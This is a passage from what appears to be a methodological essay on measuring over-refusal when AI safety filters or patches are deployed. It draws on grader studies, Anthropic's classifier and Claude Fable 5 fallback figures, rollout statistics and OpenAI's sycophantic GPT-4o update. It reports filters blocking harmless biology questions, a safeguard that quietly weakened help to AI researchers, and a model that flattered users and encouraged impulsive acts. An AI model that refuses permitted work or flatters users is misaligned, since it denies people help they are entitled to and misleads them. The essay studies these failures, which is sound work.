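People disagree about these cases as well. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators agreed on 90–95% of responses, and their disagreements included cases of partial help and requests for clarification. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of three graders with three people on 50 responses. In all five disagreements, the panel labelled the response a refusal and the majority of people did not. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reported a similar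 check of 100 responses, in which seven of the eight errors were also non-refusals labelled as refusals. These samples are small, but they suggest that a grader may also overstate how much softer refusals reduce helpfulness, so the developer can't assume that the bias favours the patch.

A graded score avoids forcing every answer into two categories. Yuan and colleagues score helpfulness from 1, for an answer with no value such as a flat refusal, to 4, for a full answer, with 3 for partial help or concrete alternatives. They also had people compare answers from two models that differed only in their safety training. Reviewers saw the answers in random order, without the models' names. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained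 model's.

Yuan and colleagues' automated helpfulness scores cover only safe answers, so the averages for two model versions can come from different sets of prompts. This matters little on harmless requests, where nearly every answer is safe. A bigger problem is that an average can hide a few severe losses. A drop of only 0.1 on this scale can mean that one prompt in 30 went from a full answer to a flat refusal.

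*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure called "useful compliance", which seems better suited to a margin. An answer counts if it is not an unwarranted refusal and scores at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness. For a model trained with one method, a grader marked 19.5% of the responses to 200 harmless prompts as refusals and only 68.5% as useful. A simple count of refusals would have treated the other 12% as successes. A developer can set a margin in percentage points for useful compliance, so that vague partial answers count as losses.

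### When the grader changes

The grader may change between tests because the developer replaces it or its provider updates it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer graders are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The study used 14,882 grading calls, including follow-up checks.

The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Gemma may have been stricter, but the difference was small and uncertain on the larger set of proposals. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each. A helpfulness test with a grader like that would have almost no assay sensitivity. The patched and unpatched models would get the same score on nearly every prompt, so the patch would pass even if it reduced helpfulness.

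The developer should save the old version's answers and grade them together with the new version's, using the same grader model, settings and instructions, so that a change of grader isn't mistaken for an effect of the patch. A stricter rubric can shift scores even when the model being tested hasn't changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a stricter rubric by instructing the same grader to choose the lower score whenever it is uncertain between two. Even an unchanged grader can give different results between runs. Glass and Miron ran theirs five times on 4.2 million examples, and more than half of the refusals flagged in any one run were not flagged in all five.

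Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before switching graders, to check whether the new grader still separates good examples from bad and ranks them in roughly the same order as the old one. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, recalibration may be enough. If the order has changed, the developer has to regrade the old results. A grader that no longer separates good from bad is unusable. The examples should resemble the real test, because the Mistral grader that failed on research proposals still worked on code reviews.

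### Testing whether a grader can replace a person

Some researchers apply equivalence and non-inferiority tests to the grader itself. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced each human annotator in turn with a language model and used TOST to check whether agreement within the group stayed about the same. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004), but the result on judgements of political claims was inconclusive (p = 0.155).

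An equivalence test can also reject a grader for increasing agreement. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a non-inferiority test. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that disagreement grows by no more than 10%. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) with the best of several prompting methods for each. The higher figure is probably partly due to luck, since each model had several chances to pass.

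About 100 items were often enough for this test, but that is far too few to check a grader of over-refusal, because at a refusal rate of 3%, 100 harmless prompts yield only about three refusals. Passing the test shows only that the grader agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. To judge a patch, the grader's error rates must also be similar on the model before and after the patch, or there must be a way to correct for the difference.

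### Correcting the result with human labels

The best-known correction comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. Rearranging the formula for the observed rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example with softer refusals, correcting the patched version's observed rate of 5.4% gives (5.4 − 2) / 0.68 = 5%, the true rate. But if the developer measured sensitivity only on the old version and used 90% for both, the corrected rate would be 3.9%, and the rise would appear to be 0.9 points instead of 2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing error rates between models can reverse the result. In a comparison on biology questions, sharing them gave a confident result in favour of the less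 accurate model.

Measuring the error rates separately requires many human labels. A random sample of 500 answers from the old version contains about 15 refusals. If the grader correctly identifies 13 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 62% to 96%, and this uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Crayton estimated error rates from 48 responses per prompt type and used them to correct a difference of 11.3 points. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

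Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate error rates. People label both versions' answers on a random subsample of prompts, and the developer calculates

rise = H + λ × (G_all − G_sample)

H is the rise according to the human labels. G_sample is the rise according to the grader on the same prompts, and G_all is the rise according to the grader on the whole test. The weight λ depends on how well the grader's labels predict the human ones. Because the human labels cover both versions, grader errors that differ between the versions do not bias the estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, the intervals from a refined version of this method contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, even when the grader was poor.

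The reduction in labeling can be modest when refusals are rare, because the grader's false flags hide much of the information about real changes. With the 90% and 98% grader and independent errors, the method reduces the number of prompts people must label by at most about 30%, from 1,900 to roughly 1,300 for a one-point margin.

Choosing which prompts people label can reduce the labelling further. Suppose the grader labels both versions' answers to 20,000 prompts and flags at least one answer on about 1,600 of them. People check all of those, plus a random 2,000 of the remaining 18,400, each weighted by 9.2. If the two versions' outcomes truly differ on 2.4% of prompts, the interval extends about 0.3 points to each side, compared with 0.5 if people had labelled 3,600 prompts at random. The unflagged sample is needed because it contains soft refusals that the grader missed. In the earlier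 example, checking only the flagged answers would remove the false alarms but still show a rise of 0.8 points instead of 2.

Human reviewers should label the answers blind, so that their expectations of the patched model don't affect their judgments. The developer can shuffle the two versions' answers together and hide the version names and the automated grader's verdicts. Clinical trials use blind assessors for the same reason, and *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* treats equal error rates across groups as typical when assessors are blind. The developer should also hide the version names from the automated grader. But blinding cannot hide differences in the answers themselves, so the grader may still miss more of the patched model's refusals if they are softer.

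## Refusal rates observed in live traffic

The software around a filter can log each request the filter blocks, so the developer can count blocks without a grader. Live traffic also contains the real mix of user requests, which test sets can only imitate. It is therefore the best evidence of how often a filter will interrupt people. It is weaker evidence of over-refusal, because nobody has labelled the requests as harmless or harmful.

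### Counting refusals before a filter acts

In a shadow deployment, a new filter scores real requests and responses but cannot block anything, and the developer counts how many requests it would have stopped. If the old filter scores the same traffic, the developer can compare the two filters as with paired results on a test set, treating each user's requests as a cluster.

Ordinary prompts contribute most of the uncertainty about overall refusal rates. Test sets rarely contain enough of them, but live traffic does. If a filter flags 0.05% of a million independent requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.046% to 0.054%.

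The number of flags in a shadow deployment can differ from the number of blocks users would experience. A shadow filter doesn't interrupt the conversation, so the user carries on and may trigger it again with the next message. A user who is actually blocked may rephrase the request and be blocked again. Counting only the first flag or block in each conversation avoids both problems.

The method also suits filters better than retrained models. A developer can have a retrained model answer the opening message of each conversation in the background, but the user writes the second message in reply to the old model's answer. A shadow filter also does not protect users while it runs, so a developer fixing a dangerous flaw may not be able to wait a month for the count.

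### A rise of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations

A developer can also run a filter over a stored sample of traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using 5,000 random conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users. A prototype filter had refused about 44% of traffic, too much for normal use. The improved filter, which covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

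Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of this work, called the rise "not statistically significant". Both publications calculate error bars for each refusal rate as a separate proportion, which ignores the pairing. If the model alone refused 1% of the conversations, treating the two rates as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the rise from −0.05 to 0.81 percentage points, which includes zero.

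However, a filter placed around an unchanged model can only add refusals. With 19 conversations newly refused and none newly answered, the Tango interval is 0.24 to 0.59 points, and the exact McNemar p-value is about 1 in 260,000. If the researchers regenerated the model's answers for the second measurement, some conversations could have switched from refused to answered by chance. Even then, the rise would be significant under the plain McNemar test unless at least 94 of the 5,000 conversations had changed in either direction.

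The sample probably did show a rise in refusals, and it also ruled out a large one. The filter would pass with a margin of one percentage point, while the result would be inconclusive with a margin of half a point. Anthropic was right to conclude that the increase was small, but the lack of statistical significance is a bad reason to think so. Two extra refusals in 500 conversations would also not have been significant, even though they would have been compatible with a rise of 1.4 points.

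The sample came from all traffic, so some of the 19 blocks may have been correct. If so, the filter made fewer than 19 unnecessary blocks, which is in its favor.

### Fixing the refusal rate first

A refusal budget is the highest refusal rate a developer will accept. The developer sets it before choosing the filter's threshold, the score at which the filter blocks. The developer then runs the filter on a sample of mostly harmless conversations, finds the lowest threshold that stays within the budget, and measures how many harmful test requests the filter blocks at that threshold.

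Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many harmful requests as possible within three limits on refusals. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench. On WildChat conversations with a single message, the filter could refuse up to 5%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a much tighter limit of 0.1% on WildChat to compare later filters.

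Comparisons between filters are fairer when each filter blocks the same share of harmless requests. Suppose filter A catches 95% of harmful test requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones, while filter B catches 85% and blocks 0.1%. If A's threshold is raised until it also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, and it then catches only 80% of harmful ones, B is the better filter at that rate.

A budget doesn't replace a non-inferiority test. The developer adjusts the threshold until the filter meets the budget on one sample, so meeting it there proves little. A 0.1% budget allows ten blocks in 10,000 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The developer needs fresh conversations to check the chosen threshold.

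A filter's refusal rate can also change with its users. Two of Cunningham and colleagues' systems had the same 0.1% budget on WildChat, but on Anthropic's own traffic one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. In another comparison at that budget, a linear probe (a small detector that reads the model's internal activity) flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. A developer who cares about scientists' access needs a separate budget for scientific requests.

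### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. A first stage that used little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate second stage, but this escalation alone would not have interrupted anyone.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its 0.05% refusal rate as a rate "on harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The paper defines the rate as the share of queries refused, which isn't the same as the share of harmless queries refused. However, the earlier figure also came from a sample of conversations, a different model and a filter for chemical weapons only, while the newer filter also covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

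In the paper's closer comparison, its version of the older design, with the 0.1% WildChat budget, refused 0.073% of production queries. The final design's 0.05% is about 32% lower. Two intermediate designs refused less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost more to run than the final one. Most of the apparent 87% improvement therefore probably comes from the tighter budget and other differences between the studies. Users still benefit from a tighter budget, but the 87% figure would mislead a developer choosing between designs.

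### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader filters, which sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch post that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

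Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, because Fable 5 could help with real laboratory science and well-resourced groups might try to misuse it. Dangerous and useful research can also look alike. In its August post, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic expected that waiting for a more precise filter would delay the model by weeks or months, so it released the model with almost all biology requests blocked. That argument is reasonable for a temporary measure, but most of the burden falls on people who ask about biology.

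Complaints followed quickly. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report in which the only user input was "hello!". It also quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said the filter flagged the word "cancer". An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters.

One safeguard initially limited the model's help with building advanced language models without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic replaced it with visible fallbacks after an outcry. A count of fallbacks would have missed the earlier downgrades, so the recorded rate could rise after the change even if the safeguard affected no more requests than before.

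On 12 June Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because of new US export controls. It restored access on 1 July with the additional cybersecurity filter, which flagged harmless coding requests more often. In August it released the narrower biology filter, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology were now much less likely to fall back. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, but now to a newer model, Opus 5.

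Anthropic said it had rewritten the filter's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It did not report how often the new filter still caught harmful requests.

Anthropic announced further reductions in interventions with Fable 5.1 in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure is probably the August result repeated, since a second cut of that size would have left about 2% of the original fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model still sends many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models, and affected teams can apply for adjusted safeguards.

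### How an average hides a blocked group

We can infer little about what happened to biology users from the launch figure of under 5%. If 4% of sessions involved biology and the filters diverted 95% of those, biology fallbacks would make up only 3.8% of all sessions. Cybersecurity fallbacks in another 1% of sessions would bring the overall rate to 4.8%, still under 5%.

A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some idea of the pattern in June. It used 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test.

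| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. But the tester used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, asked them through one program, and warned that Anthropic could change the filter at any time. A result of 15 blocks out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, and the difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The overall rate of 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects, because it averages a rate of 72% in the first four subjects with a rate of zero in the others.

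Professional testers provide better evidence because they are identifiable and used established tests, but their questions are not a sample of what users ask. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, either using a fallback model's answers when it refused or counting refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.2% to 55.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only from 75.1% to 74.9% on Vals AI's overall index. The evaluators behind another test, Agents' Last Exam, reported that the model refused about 35% of its long tasks.

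The 2025 filter had a milder version of the same problem. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, where the model alone refused 3.6%. The filter blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38-point rise in refusals across all traffic. It wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA. Chemists could therefore have been blocked much more often than the overall average suggests.

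A developer can find such groups by reporting refusals for each topic, language and account type. The earlier rules for testing groups can then limit the damage, but only for groups the developer has defined.

### Requests, sessions and users

The 2025 figure of 0.38 points is per conversation, the 2026 figure of 0.05% is per query, and the Fable 5 figure is per session, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month, with 20 requests per session, and the filter triggers once in 500 of the 10,000 sessions, always on the eleventh request. The weaker model then answers the rest of each of those 500 sessions.

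| What the developer counts | Number affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the filter flags | 500 of 200,000 | 0.25% |
| Requests that the weaker model answers | 5,000 of 200,000 | 2.5% |
| Sessions with a fallback | 500 of 10,000 | 5% |
| Users with a fallback, if 50 people have all of them | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Users with a fallback, if nobody has more than one | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |

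The difference between the first two rows matters for Claude because, after an automatic switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. One flag can therefore downgrade many later requests that the filter would have allowed. The filters also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user did not write can trigger them. Software that connects directly to the model gets a refusal by default instead of a fallback, so the same filter produces different outcomes in different products.

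The share of sessions with a flag depends on how long sessions are. If a filter flags 0.05% of requests independently, about 1% of 20-request sessions will contain a flag, and about 2% of 40-request sessions. For a coding agent that makes hundreds of requests per session, the share would be much higher. A change in how people use the model can therefore raise the per-session rate even if the filter stays the same.

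The September figure for cybersecurity uses another measure, "fewer interventions per session". If every affected session used to have five interventions and now has two, there are 60% fewer interventions but just as many interrupted sessions.

Requests that the developer leaves out of the measurement can matter even more. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 844 biological records for hazards, and some models refused to engage with many of them. Claude Sonnet 5 raised no false alarms on the harmless records it engaged with, but its false-positive rate was 37.6% when the researchers counted refusals as alarms. A developer who measures helpfulness only on answered requests could miss refusals in the same way.

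A margin for over-refusal must therefore state its unit. In the example above, one percentage point of sessions corresponds to only 0.05 points of flagged requests. The developer should report both the refusal rate per request and the share of users affected, because the rate alone does not show whether the refusals fall on a few people or on many. When calculating the interval, it is safest to treat each user as one unit, since one virologist may produce hundreds of flags.

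### What traffic leaves out

A log of blocked requests doesn't show which blocks were mistaken, so the developer can have people review a random sample. Suppose a filter blocks 500 requests in a million, and reviewers judge 320 of a random 400 to be harmless. The estimate is then 400 unnecessary blocks per million, with a 95% interval from about 380 to 420. Anthropic keeps traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find false positives, but reviewers still can't always tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one.

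The reviewers also need to define a mistake. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the filter's intended scope. According to its help page, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September, yet a large fraction of dual-use biology queries may fall back. Both can be true because a legitimate virology question is inside the intended scope. Blocking it is therefore not a false positive, even though the virologist loses help with a harmless request.

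People who have stopped asking don't appear in the log. Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions a month, including 4,000 about biology, and a filter diverts 95% of those. The overall fallback rate is 3.8%. If half the biology sessions disappear because users give up, the rate falls to 1.9%, although the filter hasn't improved. Fallback counts can also understate an improvement. If a more precise filter cuts the share of biology sessions diverted by 85%, but biology sessions double to 8,000 as word spreads, total fallbacks fall by only 70%. Users may also learn which words to avoid, which lowers the count but makes more work for them.

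Comparisons between dates mix the effect of a filter with the effects of everything else that changed. A drop in fallbacks between June and September, for example, could have several causes. In that period, Anthropic suspended and restored Fable 5, added a cybersecurity filter, changed the fallback model for biology and released Fable 5.1. It also changed which subscriptions included the model, which probably changed who used it.

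Running the old and new filters over the same day's traffic removes differences between dates from the comparison. It does not show how people would respond to the new filter, because users in a shadow deployment never encounter it.

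## Randomised rollouts to users

In a randomised rollout, the developer measures how people respond to a patch by randomly assigning each user to the old system or the patched one and comparing the two groups. Useful outcomes include whether users finish their task, whether they rephrase a request after a refusal, and whether they come back the following week.

The developer should randomly assign each user, rather than each request, to the old or patched version, because a refusal changes what a person asks next. A user with access to both versions could also resend a refused request until the old version answered it.

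Each user now sees only one version, so the efficient paired methods no longer apply. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

n ≈ 2 × p(1 − p) × (z₁ + z₂)² / m²

where p is the share of users with the outcome and m the margin, assuming that the patch has no effect. If 80% of users normally finish their task, a one-point margin requires about 25,000 users per group, compared with 1,900 prompts in the earlier paired test.

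Small rollouts can still measure what a system does. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a trial of a redesigned assistant that can pass users to a human agent, with about 1,300 users in each group. The share of responses offering to connect the user to a person fell clearly, from 9.6% to 2.5%. The share of users who solved their problem themselves rose by 5 points, but the interval ran from 2 points worse to 12 points better. This outcome mattered most to users, and the trial was too small to meet a one-point margin for it.

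An average over all users can also hide serious harm to a few. Suppose each group has 100,000 users, half of whom normally return the next week. The patch interrupts 1,000 people in its group, and only 30% of them return. The overall return rate falls by 0.2 points, with an interval of about 0.4 points on either side, so the patch meets a one-point margin. The developer can find the harm by also running the new filter on the unpatched group, without interrupting anyone, and comparing only the users it flags in each group. Among flagged users, the return rate falls by 20 points, plus or minus 4.

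### Spotify's guardrail rule

Online companies have run experiments like this for years, and they usually track several outcomes at once. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify decides whether to ship a change. Success metrics are outcomes the change should improve, and guardrail metrics are those it must not worsen by more than a margin. For example, a team might want people to play more music without listening to podcasts much less. The team ships the change if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.

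A patch needs only one success metric to pass, so the team divides the false-positive limit among the success metrics. It must pass every guardrail, so by the intersection-union rule each guardrail can be tested at the full limit, but the tests need more power.

Suppose a team wants at most a 5% risk of shipping a useless change and at least an 80% chance of shipping a good one. It has two success metrics and four guardrails, which were the median numbers across the 1,296 Spotify experiments analysed in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026).

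| | Error limit per test | Power per test |
|---|---|---|
| Success metrics | 5% / 2 = 2.5% | 96% |
| Guardrails | 5% | 96% |

The 96% power figure comes from dividing the 20% risk of missing a good change by five, with one share for each of the four guardrails and one for the success metrics together. With only 80% power per test, four independent guardrails would all pass 41% of the time. With 96%, they would all pass 85% of the time, but each guardrail test would require about 86% more users.

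The success metric for a safety patch would be a reduction in harm, but harmful requests are usually too rare in a rollout to measure it. The developer can instead show the reduction on a test set and use the rollout only to check guardrail metrics. Spotify does something similar when a team already intends to ship a change and only wants to check that nothing breaks. If the developer uses several kinds of harm as success metrics, each also needs a guardrail. Otherwise a patch could pass by reducing help with phishing even if it increased help with malware.

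One of Schultzberg's arguments for leaving guardrail tests uncorrected is that mistakenly passing a guardrail does no harm if the change truly improved a success metric, because shipping was then the right decision. This does not hold for safety patches, since a patch can truly reduce harm but still block far too many harmless requests. The correction is still unnecessary, but only because each guardrail test limits the risk of missing such damage to 5%.

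Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric is significantly worse, even within its margin, which guards against margins that are too wide. Another check compares the sizes of the groups. If the software should split users evenly but records 50,000 in one group and 49,000 in the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The patched system may be failing to record some users, perhaps those who left after an error, which would make the comparison unreliable.

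Non-inferiority tests need so many users that companies often avoid them. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes a weaker guardrail that only checks for significant deterioration and needs no extra users. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, criticise a similar rule, which they say most experimentation platforms use, because changes pass it easily in small tests. Their alternative, developed at Meta, estimates the expected loss from shipping, which is the probability of damage multiplied by its average size if it occurs. The company ships a change if the expected loss is below one threshold, blocks it if the loss is above a higher one, and has people review anything in between.

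Unlike a test for significant damage, expected loss makes a noisier result look worse. When the measured effect is zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error. But it does not limit false acceptance the way a margin does. If the company blocks patches whose expected loss exceeds one point, and the standard error is also one point, a patch that truly makes things worse by one point would still pass about 46% of the time. Expected loss reproduced most of an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, but so did the simpler probability that a change had done any damage. It is a sensible way to decide which inconclusive results need review, but it cannot replace the non-inferiority test.

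### Checking the results every day

A rollout produces new data every day, and the developer may want to ship as soon as the interval falls below the margin. Suppose a patch raises over-refusal by exactly the margin. A single test at the one-sided 2.5% level has a 2.5% chance of accepting it. If the developer repeats the test after each of ten equal batches of users and ships at the first pass, the chance rises to about 10%, because a chance run of good results can end the test before later data correct it.

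The same problem occurs when researchers look for an effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation in which nothing had an effect and the researchers tested for one after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests had a false positive rate far above 5%, while tests designed for continuous checking stayed below 5%.

A group-sequential test fixes the problem by spreading the permitted error over a planned series of checks. With five equally spaced checks, the common O'Brien–Fleming design uses an interval of 4.56 standard errors on each side at the first check, 2.63 at the third and 2.04 at the last, so an early pass requires very strong evidence. The final check is only slightly stricter than in a test with a single check, so the developer needs at most about 3% more users.

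Always-valid intervals let the developer check at any time without a schedule. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) develops the idea for online experiments, and Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe its use in Adobe's software. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference at one planned moment. An always-valid series of intervals has at least a 95% chance of containing it at every moment. In a widely used version, each interval extends to either side by

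standard error × √((1 + 1/x) × (ln(1 + x) + 2 ln 20))

where x grows in proportion to the number of users, at a rate that the developer fixes in advance. At its narrowest, this is about 3.03 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the developer needs about 2.4 times as many users for an interval of the same width. Spotify almost always uses group-sequential tests for this reason, since its data arrive in batches.

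For a safety patch, the developer often needs to stop early only if something goes wrong. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a plan in which the developer checks repeatedly for significant damage but runs the non-inferiority test once, at the end. With ten checks, the chance of accepting a harmless change fell only from 79.9% to 79.3%. Stopping early can only prevent acceptance under this plan, so frequent checks cannot make a bad patch more likely to be accepted. The plan suits most rollouts, because a developer can withdraw a damaging patch quickly and has less reason to hurry the final approval.

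### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively.

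The company's offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. It had also given the update to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the model. Drawing on interviews with employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that these users were also more likely to return each day.

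Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it decided that the testers' impressions did not outweigh the positive results from users, which it later called "the wrong call". One likely cause of the sycophancy was that OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, so the model had learned partly from the same kind of approval that the company then used to judge it.

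OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version was also too flattering. OpenAI kept it partly because an earlier one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. A new model could therefore have passed a non-inferiority test against the previous version while still being too flattering.

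OpenAI then said it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if user experiments looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These changes address the failure better than running the experiment on more users, which would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

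### When users prefer a worse system

Later experiments support the GPT-4o result. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to three AI systems, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

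Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different standing instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, a version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. Yet participants who discussed policy or worked on emails with the more accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying. The quality of their final emails did not differ significantly, but with about 50 people per version, this doesn't show the versions were equally useful. Participants also did not rate the deliberately sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, so more flattery does not always increase approval.

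Engagement after a refusal is also hard to interpret. A model may refuse a risky prompt on one occasion and answer it on another, so Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did after near-identical prompts that were refused or answered. This gave 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model and one collection of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six were indistinguishable from zero. One of those, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, pointed towards more messages after refusals, but 78% of the follow-ups that contained any text retried or escalated the refused request, which a message count would record as engagement. Because the prompts were risky, some of the users who left had probably received a correct refusal.

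A developer should judge helpfulness by what users achieve, such as whether their code passes its tests or independent reviewers find the final answer correct. A sudden fall in return visits is a good reason to investigate, but it should not block a patch by itself, because a patch that stops a model from encouraging someone's delusions may well make that person visit less often.

### Patches that cannot wait

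A randomised rollout leaves some users on the old system, which may be unacceptable if that system has a dangerous flaw. As Kireyev points out, an experiment on refusals means deliberately answering risky prompts that the new policy would refuse. Attackers can also open new accounts until one is assigned to the unpatched group.

If the possible harm is moderate, the developer can release the patch to nearly everyone and hold back a small random group. When the patched group is very large, the size of the holdback determines the precision. In the earlier example with a one-point margin for task completion, a holdback of about 12,600 users would be enough, half as many as each group needs in an even split. That is 0.6% of users in a service with two million. The developer could draw the holdback from verified accounts to make attacks less likely, but the result would then apply only to such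 accounts.

If even a small holdback is too dangerous, the developer can patch everyone, run the old filter in shadow mode, and have reviewers check the requests that only the new filter blocks. To learn how people react to being blocked, the developer can compare users whose requests scored just above the blocking threshold with users whose requests scored just below it. These groups should be fairly similar, but the developer will learn little about requests far from the threshold. Kireyev's method is less useful here because a filter usually gives the same request the same score every time.

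An urgent patch may also need a wider margin at first. The two-stage rule adapted from diabetes drugs sets a two-point limit at release and a one-point limit by a deadline. The deadline matters as much as the margin because extra refusals accumulate. With ten million harmless requests a week, a two-point rise in the refusal rate causes 800,000 extra refusals in four weeks and more than ten million in a year.

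The usual objection to provisional limits is that they tend to stay. Once the emergency has passed, the team moves on to other work, and a dangerous answer would embarrass the company more than thousands of unnecessary refusals. Limits do sometimes loosen. Claude Fable 5's broad launch filters for biology did after about two months, but users had no deadline.

An expiry date helps only if the developer would act on it. No developer will restore a dangerous flaw because a helpfulness test is late, so automatic removal is credible only for patches against minor harms. For patches against serious harms, the wider margin should expire instead of the patch. To keep the patch after that date, the developer would have to pass the stricter test, narrow the patch, or have someone outside the team that built it approve a short extension and publish the latest interval for over-refusal.

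## Choosing a margin from the cost of an unnecessary refusal

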